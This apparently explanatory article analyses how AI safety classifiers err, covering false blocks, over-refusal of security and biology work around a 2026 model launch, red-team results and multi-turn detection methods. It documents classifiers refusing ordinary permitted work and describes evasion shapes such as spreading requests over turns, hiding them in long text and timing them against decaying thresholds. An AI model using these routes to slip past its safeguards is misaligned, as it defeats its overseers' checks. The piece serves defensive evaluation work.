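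The flag rate is an upper limit on false blocks, since a guard that flags 0.05% of messages can't wrongly block more than 0.05% of them. For a more exact estimate, an operator can have people review a random sample of the flags. Reviewing 400 is enough to estimate precision (the share of flags that were correct) to within about five percentage points. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate is roughly the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong.

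People in the industry also confuse the trigger rate with the false-positive rate. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, quotes Varin Khera, chief technology officer of a security company, as saying that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5% for its Fable 5 model. Anthropic had actually reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which includes correct flags.

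### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

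In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for the wider coverage: it was concerned that well-funded groups would use the model for dangerous research, and the model had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus would need it too.

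Anthropic later added that harmless research can look very much like harmful research. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. In terms of the cost rule, it gave missed harm a very high weight and false blocks a fairly low one, since blocked users still got an answer from Opus, and both weights lower the threshold.

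Security researchers objected within days. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including requests to read a blog post. Security specialist Matt Suiche said that even asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Khera's company found that ordinary terms from defensive work often triggered a fallback, and argued that defenders lost access just when they most needed it. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

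Some critics doubted that the blocks protected anyone. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger told Mitchell that safeguards on language models fail against even lazy attackers, who already have equivalent tools. If so, nearly all the harm from the blocks falls on honest users. The tests before launch don't support the claim about lazy attackers. An outside bug bounty, which paid people to find weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test.

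The complaints are compatible with the 5% figure because it is an average over all sessions. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the guard interrupted all of them, it would still trigger in only 4% of sessions. Outside tests of the model show that refusals are concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

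| Test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 38% |

Fable 5 refused at least 37.62% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus then got right, so it leaves out any refused questions that Opus got wrong. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, but lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

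### How Anthropic moved the boundary

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity guard first, making it block more. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls in response on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company also said that, in its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had not unlocked anything unique to Fable 5.

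On August 6, Anthropic updated the biology guard with a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier, which together cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. After the update, Fable 5 could interpret lab results and help doctors with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

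Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says the changes address a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

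These percentages could come from three different changes. Raising a threshold removes false blocks but can't reduce misses and may add to them. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error. Rewriting the policy changes which blocks count as errors. Here are three versions of an invented biology guard.

| 1,000 biology requests | Blocked at launch | Blocked after raising the threshold | Blocked after retraining |
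|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| 80 dual-use research | 80 | 52 | 78 |
| 900 ordinary questions | 880 | 80 | 50 |
| Total | 980 | 147 | 147 |

Raising the threshold and retraining the guard each cut blocks by 85%, but raising the threshold lets through five harmful requests and retraining lets through one. Whether the blocks at launch count as errors depends on the policy. Most of the 880 blocked questions are correct blocks if the policy restricts nearly all biology, but if it permits ordinary questions, the same blocks give a 98% false-positive rate on them.

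Anthropic changed both the policy and the training of its biology guard. The company says the new guard still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often, so the 85% figure doesn't show how many more harmful messages the new guard misses, if any.

The 60% figure reflects both a policy change and better classification. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 generally was not, so some of the eliminated interventions had been correct under the old policy. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives in one place and in interventions in another. It also applies the 85% figure to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, whereas the August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks.

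Anthropic's definition of a false positive also varies. In describing its cybersecurity policy, it includes harmless requests that it deliberately blocks as a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which would exclude those deliberate blocks. Under the *System Card* definition, a company could widen its margin and block more harmless requests without reporting more false positives.

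The system card includes a more direct test. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's guard blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the guards of two less capable models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Using older models' traffic helps because security workers whom Fable 5 kept blocking may have stopped bringing it their work. As of September, Anthropic said its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies they were higher for cybersecurity.

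The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against it in a sample taken from the first round of testing. Raising a threshold could not have reduced both refusals and successful attacks. However, people had designed those attacks against the first version, and nobody had yet looked for weaknesses in the second.

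### Why missed harm is mostly unknown

Operators learn about false blocks because the people affected complain. Someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it, and the guard's logs show only that the message passed. To find missed harm, someone has to search the traffic that the guard passed.

In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.05%, the guard passes 998,550 messages, of which 50 are harmful. A person reading passed messages at random would find a harmful one about every 20,000 messages. For an estimate accurate to within about 40%, they would need to find 30, which would mean reading 600,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, that would take 5,000 hours.

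A second AI model could do most of the reading. If it had the same error rates as the guard but made its mistakes independently, it would flag 45 of the 50 missed messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, and people could check all of those in a day or two. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it learned from similar examples, it will tend to miss the same messages as the guard, and the operator will underestimate how much harm the guard misses.

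Reviewers can also save work by concentrating on messages that nearly triggered the guard. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built suits this well, because it escalates about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage and blocks only 0.05%. Out of a million messages, the second stage clears about 54,500. Suppose the system misses 50 harmful messages and 40 of them are in that group. Reviewers would find one in every 1,360 or so messages there, compared with one in 94,500 among messages that the probe never escalated. Reviewing the cleared group gives a good estimate of the harmful messages missed there, but provides almost no information about the other ten, which may include the best-disguised requests.

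Reviewers also need to recognise harm. A message about breaking into a network may look the same whether the break-in is a crime or an authorised, paid security test. Experts disagree even when they have all the text. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Disagreement at that rate matters little when estimating common errors, but it can make estimates of rare ones unreliable.

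Privacy rules limit who can search traffic for guard errors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions under that rule. Anthropic has since developed a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Anthropic's staff would have less direct access to the messages its guards missed.

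Developers therefore rely heavily on tests where they already know which requests are harmful. Fable 5.1's guard reached the top score for recall on Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Such a test can reveal a guard that has stopped working, but it can't measure further improvement once a guard catches everything in it. It also can't show how a guard handles requests that the test's builders did not think of.

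Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers some of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues paid up to $35,000 for attacks on their guards. They counted a serious weakness when a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and one in 198,000 against the final system. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system is probably stronger, but these counts alone don't establish that.

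One weakness in 198,000 attempts can't be read as the guard's miss rate on harmful messages, because an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse and share it. The count also depends on the questions and the attackers. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, the hardest of ten questions was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. For one of the later systems, the paid programme found no method that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts found some with automated tools and considerable effort.

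Red-teaming can also uncover failures unrelated to the classifier's scores. In one apparent universal jailbreak reported to Sharma and colleagues, the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those replies as caught.

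## How do small errors add up over a long chat?

If a guard wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, it will interrupt about one harmless chat in 50 when each chat has 20 messages. The figure depends on how long the chats are and whether the guard's mistakes repeatedly affect the same people.

### The chance of at least one false block

Let a be the false-positive rate per message. Each harmless message passes with probability 1 − a. If errors are independent, all n messages in a harmless chat pass with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false block is

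1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per message | 20 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% |

When n × a is small, the result is close to n × a, so doubling the length of a chat nearly doubles the risk.

The formula can also be solved for the flag rate per message, which is 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) if a guard interrupts a share B of chats with n messages each. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, would therefore mean a flag rate below about 0.26% per message if every session had 20 messages, or below about 0.026% if every session had 200.

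### Errors that fall on the same people

A guard's errors cluster within chats because people tend to return to the same subjects in the same style. If a is the share of harmless messages the guard blocks and n is the number of messages in each chat, the share of harmless chats with at least one false block is between a and n × a, no matter how the errors cluster. It equals a if the guard blocks every message in a few chats and none in the rest, and n × a if no chat has more than one false block.

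If a, the rate of false blocks per message, is 0.1% and each chat has 20 messages, between 0.1% and 2% of chats are interrupted. The independent formula gives 1.98%, so at low error rates it is close to the worst case. When errors cluster, fewer chats are interrupted, but the people affected are blocked repeatedly.

Here is an invented example in which 2% of users are nurses and security engineers, whose ordinary questions resemble harmful ones.

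| Users | False-positive rate per message | Chance of a false block in one 20-message chat | Chance in ten such chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and security engineers (2%) | 4% | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| All users | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| If everyone had the same rate | 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% |

The nurses and engineers receive about 80% of all false blocks. An operator who looked only at the average of 0.1% would miss this, but one who counted false blocks per user would see it.

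False alarms cluster this way in real guards. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a filter that looks for suspicious phrases across a whole conversation, and it flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless chats (1.2%). The false alarms came from role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. Such a filter would flag a novelist who role-plays scenes every day far more often than the average suggests.

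### Missed harm over several turns

Suppose a user makes three harmful requests in one chat, and the guard has a 40% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the guard misses all three in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of such chats. If the misses are fully correlated, it misses all three in 40% of such chats.

Most cases probably fall in between. Say a third of these users disguise their requests so well that the guard misses 90% of them, while it misses 15% of everyone else's. The average miss rate is still 40%, but the guard misses all three requests in 24.5% of chats, nearly four times the rate if misses were independent. Even when the guard catches the third request, the user may already have harmful answers to the first two.

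Repeated attempts favour a determined user, who needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An honest user who is wrongly blocked is more likely to give up. Corll cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that spreading an attack over several turns is roughly equivalent to retrying a single-turn attack, with success rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Correlation between attempts helps the defender, because repeating a request doesn't help the user if the guard recognises it every time.

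### One flagged message, many blocked turns

Chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, so a guard that reads the history judges old messages again along with each new one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that a user who switches back to Opus 5 after a fallback may trigger another one if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the original message often helps.

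Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Resending the same request to the same model usually fails too.

Anthropic's interface for developers can also use "sticky routing", which *Refusals and fallback* describes as sending later turns of a conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for attempts with the original model that would predictably fail, but one false block can then keep a user from the better model for the rest of the chat.

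If a guard has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and each false block affects every later message, on average about 1% of the messages in harmless 20-message chats are affected, which is ten times the per-message rate. In 50-message chats, the figure is about 2.5%.

This can be hard to see in the logs. With sticky routing, turns after a block go straight to the fallback model and produce no new refusals, so a false block followed by 15 rerouted turns counts as one flag. Without sticky routing, the same mistake could produce 16 flags.

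### Files and search results

Files, search results and stored memory give a guard more text to judge. If it scores each piece separately, each one adds another chance of a false block. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a defence against hidden instructions in retrieved text wrongly filtered 5.7% of legitimate retrievals or gave them extra scrutiny. Most of these errors involved text worded like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. At that rate, if errors are independent, a task with ten retrievals would have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm.

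The effect is different if the guard gives the added text and the user's message a single score. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on prompts with and without added harmless Wikipedia passages. On harmful prompts, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages therefore made the guards more lenient, reducing false blocks and increasing missed harm. A single passage caused most of the effect.

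### A budget for the whole conversation

An operator can limit false blocks per conversation instead of per message. The simplest way is to divide the per-conversation limit by the number of messages. For example, to interrupt at most 0.1% of harmless 20-message chats, a guard could wrongly block no more than about 0.005% of messages.

A limit that strict can let many more harmful messages through. Suppose the logits for harmless and harmful messages follow bell curves with means of −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 2. Lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.005% per message then reduces the share of harmful messages the guard catches from 82% to 54%.

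Chats also have no fixed length. One solution is to raise the threshold as the chat goes on, so that message k gets a share 1 / (k(k + 1)) of the budget. These shares add up to at most 1 for any number of messages, so the limit holds however long the chat is and however the errors cluster. With a budget of 1%, the first message gets a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the tenth 0.009% and the fiftieth 0.0004%. But the guard also becomes less likely to catch harm as the chat goes on, so a user who knows this can wait until late in the chat to send a harmful message.

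Dividing the budget is also stricter than necessary when errors cluster, because several false blocks in one chat count as only one interrupted chat. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid this by taking the highest score in each harmless sequence and setting the threshold from those maximums. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a similar rule. If k of m harmless test conversations contain a score that would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

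(k + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ budget

With a false-alarm limit of 1% and 1,000 harmless test conversations, the threshold can falsely flag at most nine of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 1% on average over the test samples an operator might draw. Sadhuka and colleagues' method needs at least 299 harmless conversations to give 95% confidence that a particular threshold meets the limit, and more if any of them are allowed to trigger a false alarm.

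Both methods assume that future chats resemble the test chats, including in length. If a threshold is set on ten-message chats and users start having 100-message ones, false alarms will exceed the budget. Calibrated scores don't solve this problem, because they don't show how often a harmless conversation will reach a given score at least once.

### Pooling evidence over turns

A guard that judges each message alone treats ten doubtful messages the same as one. Averaging the scores doesn't help. In Corll's example, every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, so the average stays at 0.5 however long the chat continues, and the chat passes.

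Corll instead takes the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, plus bonuses for signs such as rising scores. Four suspicious turns scored at 0.5 give 0.95, which triggers a block, while one suspicious turn out of four, scored at 0.3, gives 0.41. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, nearly all of which Corll had assembled from single prompts. But because it uses the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, 20 suspicious turns out of 20 score no higher than four out of four.

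Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a classical method from the 1940s, does let evidence build up. After each message, it updates the ratio

probability of the results so far if the chat is harmful / probability if it is harmless

The test raises an alarm if the ratio reaches an upper limit, declares the chat harmless if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another message. If B is the acceptable false-alarm rate and M is the acceptable miss rate, the upper limit is (1 − M) / B (*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, 2026), and the lower limit is usually M / (1 − B). *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the test to check AI agents for faults, notes that no other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

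Suppose a guard with a low threshold flags 5% of messages in harmless chats and 50% in harmful ones. Blocking on every flag would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-message chats. Wald's test instead tracks the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless across the chat. Each flag multiplies the ratio by 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, and each pass multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53. If B, the share of harmless chats blocked, is set at 1% and M, the share of harmful chats missed, at 10%, the test blocks the chat when the ratio reaches 90 and judges it harmless when the ratio falls to 0.10.

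| Message | Guard's verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 10 |
| 2 | Pass | 5.3 |
| 3 | Flag | 53 |
| 4 | Pass | 28 |
| 5 | Flag | 277 (alarm) |

The test needs at least two flags, so an operator would still want a separate, high threshold to stop a single message that is plainly harmful.

Wald's test also assumes that a chat is harmful or harmless from the start. In this example, four passes in a row bring the ratio down to 0.08 and the test stops checking, so it would miss a user who turns to a harmful subject in the fifth message. An operator can remove the lower limit and set the upper one at 1 / B, here 100. Sadhuka and colleagues explain that this keeps false alarms within the budget for a chat of any length if the ratio is exact. But the ratio keeps falling during a harmless opening, and after 20 passes it would take eight flags in a row to trigger an alarm.

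CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is designed to detect such changes. One version adds up the logarithms of the same factors but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long harmless opening doesn't offset later flags. With Wald's upper limit of 90, two flags in a row would trigger an alarm at any point in the chat. But a harmless 20-message chat has a 4.4% chance of two flags in a row, well above the 1% budget, and the chance is higher in longer chats. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

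Both tests multiply the factors as if each flag were independent evidence, so clustered errors are a problem for both. If the guard flags 30% of a security engineer's harmless messages, the ratio tends to rise, and a long enough chat will almost certainly trigger an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio from the whole sequence of scores, with a small classifier trained for each step, and then use separate harmless sequences to set the alarm limit.

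They tested this on AI systems answering questions, to stop the ones heading for a wrong answer. The results below are from one dataset, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Threshold set from the highest scores | 12% | 36% |
| Pooled ratio | 31% | 78% |

Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage for pooling when they compared it with a simple threshold on harmful chats. A version of the pooled test caught the most harm when Llama Guard scored each turn of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chat model. On single replies scored token by token, the simple threshold caught more. The threshold also raised its alarms earlier in both cases, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues had found pooling faster. This disagreement may come partly from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They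 counted only the cases each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With Llama Guard, the share of harmful conversations caught levelled off below 80%. The share caught came close to 100% on the single replies, where the guard had been trained for that task.

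## How does the earlier conversation change a guard's error rates?

The same message can be harmless in one chat and harmful in another. In each row below, the earlier message makes the difference.

| Latest message | Harmless after | Worrying after |
|---|---|---|
| How long before he falls asleep? | The vet gave my dog a sedative for the journey. | I put sleeping tablets in my flatmate's tea. |
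| I want to destroy him. What's my best move? | I'm playing chess against my brother. | I still have private photos of my ex-boyfriend. |
| What time does that office close? | I need to collect a parcel. | My ex works there and has a restraining order against me. |

On their own, the first and third messages look ordinary and the second looks alarming. A guard that scores only the latest message gives that message the same score in both chats, so it gets one of the two wrong at any threshold. A guard that also sees the history can get both right, but the extra text can also cause new errors. Its error rates may go up or down, depending on how many messages require the history to be judged correctly and how well the guard uses it.

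### What research on toxic comments found

Researchers first measured the effect of earlier conversation using online comments. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked two groups of people whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. One group read each comment alone, while the other also read the previous comment and the discussion title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

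The 5.2% figure understates the effect, because few of the comments were toxic. The group that saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, nine of which the other group had labelled harmless. A guard that copied the context-free labels would miss nine of the 16 toxic comments (56%), and four of its 11 flags would be false. Some of the 13 changes are probably ordinary disagreement, since different people labelled each version. But in a larger sample, people labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it, a gap far too large to be chance.

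Classifiers improved little when they were also given the previous comment. Perspective, a publicly available toxicity detector, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 without the previous comment and 0.82 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each round of testing included only about 30 toxic comments, so the tests could easily have missed a real improvement. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) calls the early findings discouraging because classifiers that used context did no better than those that ignored it, and sometimes did worse.

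For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for 10,000 comments, both with and without the previous comment shown. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of them. Context does matter for some comments. For example, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until one reads the question before it, about the title of a "hell out" film. The toxicity classifier Perspective made smaller errors when given the previous comment, but only on comments where context had clearly changed people's judgement. The improvement didn't show across the whole dataset because so many comments didn't need context.

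The two studies disagree about whether context usually makes comments look more or less toxic. In the Wikipedia study, context more often made comments look worse, but Xenos and colleagues found that with context, the share of people calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Part of this gap may arise because ten people rated each comment without context and only five rated it with context. If 5% of people would call a comment toxic, the chance that at least one rater does is 40% with ten raters and 23% with five. Many scores would therefore fall to zero even if context had no effect.

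Context matters much more on contentious subjects. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used hate words to find 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, then had people label each reply as hateful, opposed to hate, or neutral. When people saw the first comment as well, 38.3% of the labels were different, though here too different people labelled each version. Of the replies labelled as opposing hate with context, 18.7% were labelled hateful without it. A guard that judged those replies alone would tend to block people for objecting to abuse. Adding context raised the classifier's average F1 score only from 0.58 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Nearly half of the errors that context corrected were on replies too vague to judge alone.

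*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what makes a comment toxic, not just an extra clue for the classifier. If so, adding history to a guard's input is not enough when its training labels come from people who read each message alone, because the guard would learn to reproduce judgements made without that history.

### Why chats with an assistant differ

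In a chat with an assistant, the danger is mostly in the reply, whereas a toxic comment usually does harm through its own words. A message as short as "yes, go on" can request anything the assistant has just offered to write, and users often refer back with messages such as "now do the same for the second one". A guard that scores such a message without the earlier conversation has almost no information about what the user is requesting.

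Chat users also write much of the history themselves, whereas the previous comment on a forum usually comes from someone else. A user can claim to be a nurse or a novelist, and the guard can't check. History that excuses a message is weaker evidence than history that makes it worrying, because people have much more reason to invent an innocent purpose than a harmful one.

Even so, guards probably need little history to judge many messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested chat models on real conversations and found that they often answered about as well with part of the history removed, and that many follow-up questions contained enough instruction to be answered on their own. The study used another language model to judge the quality of answers and did not test guards. If the same is true of guards' verdicts, history matters for a minority of messages, as it did for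 comments, though that minority could still include much of the harm.

### Scoring the reply with its prompt

The smallest useful piece of history is the prompt that led to a reply. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's older system, which checked inputs and outputs separately, with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. They had found two kinds of attack that got past the older system. In one, the request was scattered through a long, harmless text and became recognisable only once the model began to answer. In the other, the reply used code words that made sense only next to the prompt, so a guard that scored the reply alone could miss them.

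| | Separate checks | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by paid testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 2 |
| Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Methods that worked on all eight test questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in the first week of production | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Chat model in the attack tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Computing cost | 100% | 150% |

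Both rates fell by about half. The fall in refusals is encouraging because both systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat. But the production figures come from different weeks, when users may have asked about different things.

The evidence on weaknesses is less strong than the ratio implies. At the older system's rate, testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, with roughly a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The evidence is stronger if we include Anthropic's two later systems, which also score the reply together with the prompt. Across all three systems, testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. But the later systems also had newer models, and testers faced partly different questions.

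It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from context. The older system scored replies with a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so the new system needed more compute. A larger model might have done better even without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference in chat models had much effect, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. To isolate the effect of context, they would have needed to test guards of the same size with and without the prompt.

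### From short prompts to chats

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested longer histories. They ran 16 classifiers on short prompts and on chats with several turns, all about cybersecurity. In the harmful chats, which the researchers generated, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually becomes openly malicious. The harmless chats develop in a similar way but never become malicious. Each probe kept the threshold the researchers had chosen on short prompts.

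| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, chats | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 11.41% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 63.32% |
| Probe that takes the peak of a moving average | 16.78% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 5.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 13.51% |
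| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 20.85% |

The selected probe's rise in false alarms could easily be due to chance. All the false-alarm rates for chats are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 harmless chats. If so, the probe flagged seven of them, compared with about 10 of 149 short prompts. Across all 16 classifiers, the false-alarm rate rose for eight and fell for eight. These false alarms are on hard negatives, so ordinary chats should produce far fewer.

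The rise in missed attacks is much better established. The selected probe's miss rate rose by 18 points, too much to be chance, and 14 of the 16 classifiers missed a larger share of attacks in chats than in short prompts. One likely reason is that only 41 of the probes' 3,175 training examples were attacks spread over several turns. Gemini Flash, a general model working from a written prompt, had no such training to skew it towards short prompts, and its miss rate rose by only 5 points. The attacks in chats may therefore be somewhat harder to detect, with the rest of the selected probe's rise due to how it was built and trained. The comparison is rough because the chats are not longer versions of the short prompts.

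The averaging probe missed most attacks in chats, while the peak probe flagged most chats whether or not they contained an attack. Both problems become extreme in very long inputs.

### A short request in a long text

As mentioned earlier, the averaging probe missed 99% of harmful requests hidden in around 900,000 tokens of computer code. A worked example shows how strong the dilution is. Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens a logit of −2 on average, and gives each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request a logit of 6. With ten harmless tokens around the request, the average is

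(20 × 6 − 10 × 2) / 30 = 3.3

and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is −1.9998. To bring it up to zero, each harmful token would need a logit of about 90,000. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because the averages for different harmless texts vary by much more than the 0.0002 that the request adds.

Taking the maximum score over all tokens avoids this dilution, but each additional token then adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional message does in a long chat. The table shows the chance of flagging a harmless text if errors are independent.

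| Chance of a false alarm per token | Text of 1,000 tokens | Text of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% |
| 2 in 1 million | 0.2% | 83% |

The long-text figures are close to those for two real probes that used the maximum, which flagged 7.76% and 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The same probes flagged only 0.3% and 1.12% of short ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would have had little warning that the second probe would flag most harmless long ones.

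Another weakness of these probes is that mildly high scores from unrelated parts of a long text can add up to a flag. Each probe has several scorers, called heads, with different learned weights. Each head takes its highest score from anywhere in the text, and the probe adds these scores. The probe that flagged 82% had 20 heads, but the number of heads can't fully explain that rate, because another 20-head probe that used the maximum flagged only 6.53%. Results for this type of probe also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

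Language models used as guards can also miss a short request in a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The larger Flash and Pro models did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones. An operator who uses a small guard to save money should therefore test it at the full length of the product's chats.

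### Why accuracy fell in a medical test

In *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a medical test, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, one of the largest published drops. The test started with 466 unsafe questions that patients might ask, in five categories such as harmful advice, misinformation and unlicensed practice. A separate AI model played a user who pushed back over three more turns, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training. The classifier, GPT-4.1-mini with a written prompt, used the full conversation history to assign each turn to one of the five categories or to "benign".

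| Classifier's answer | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
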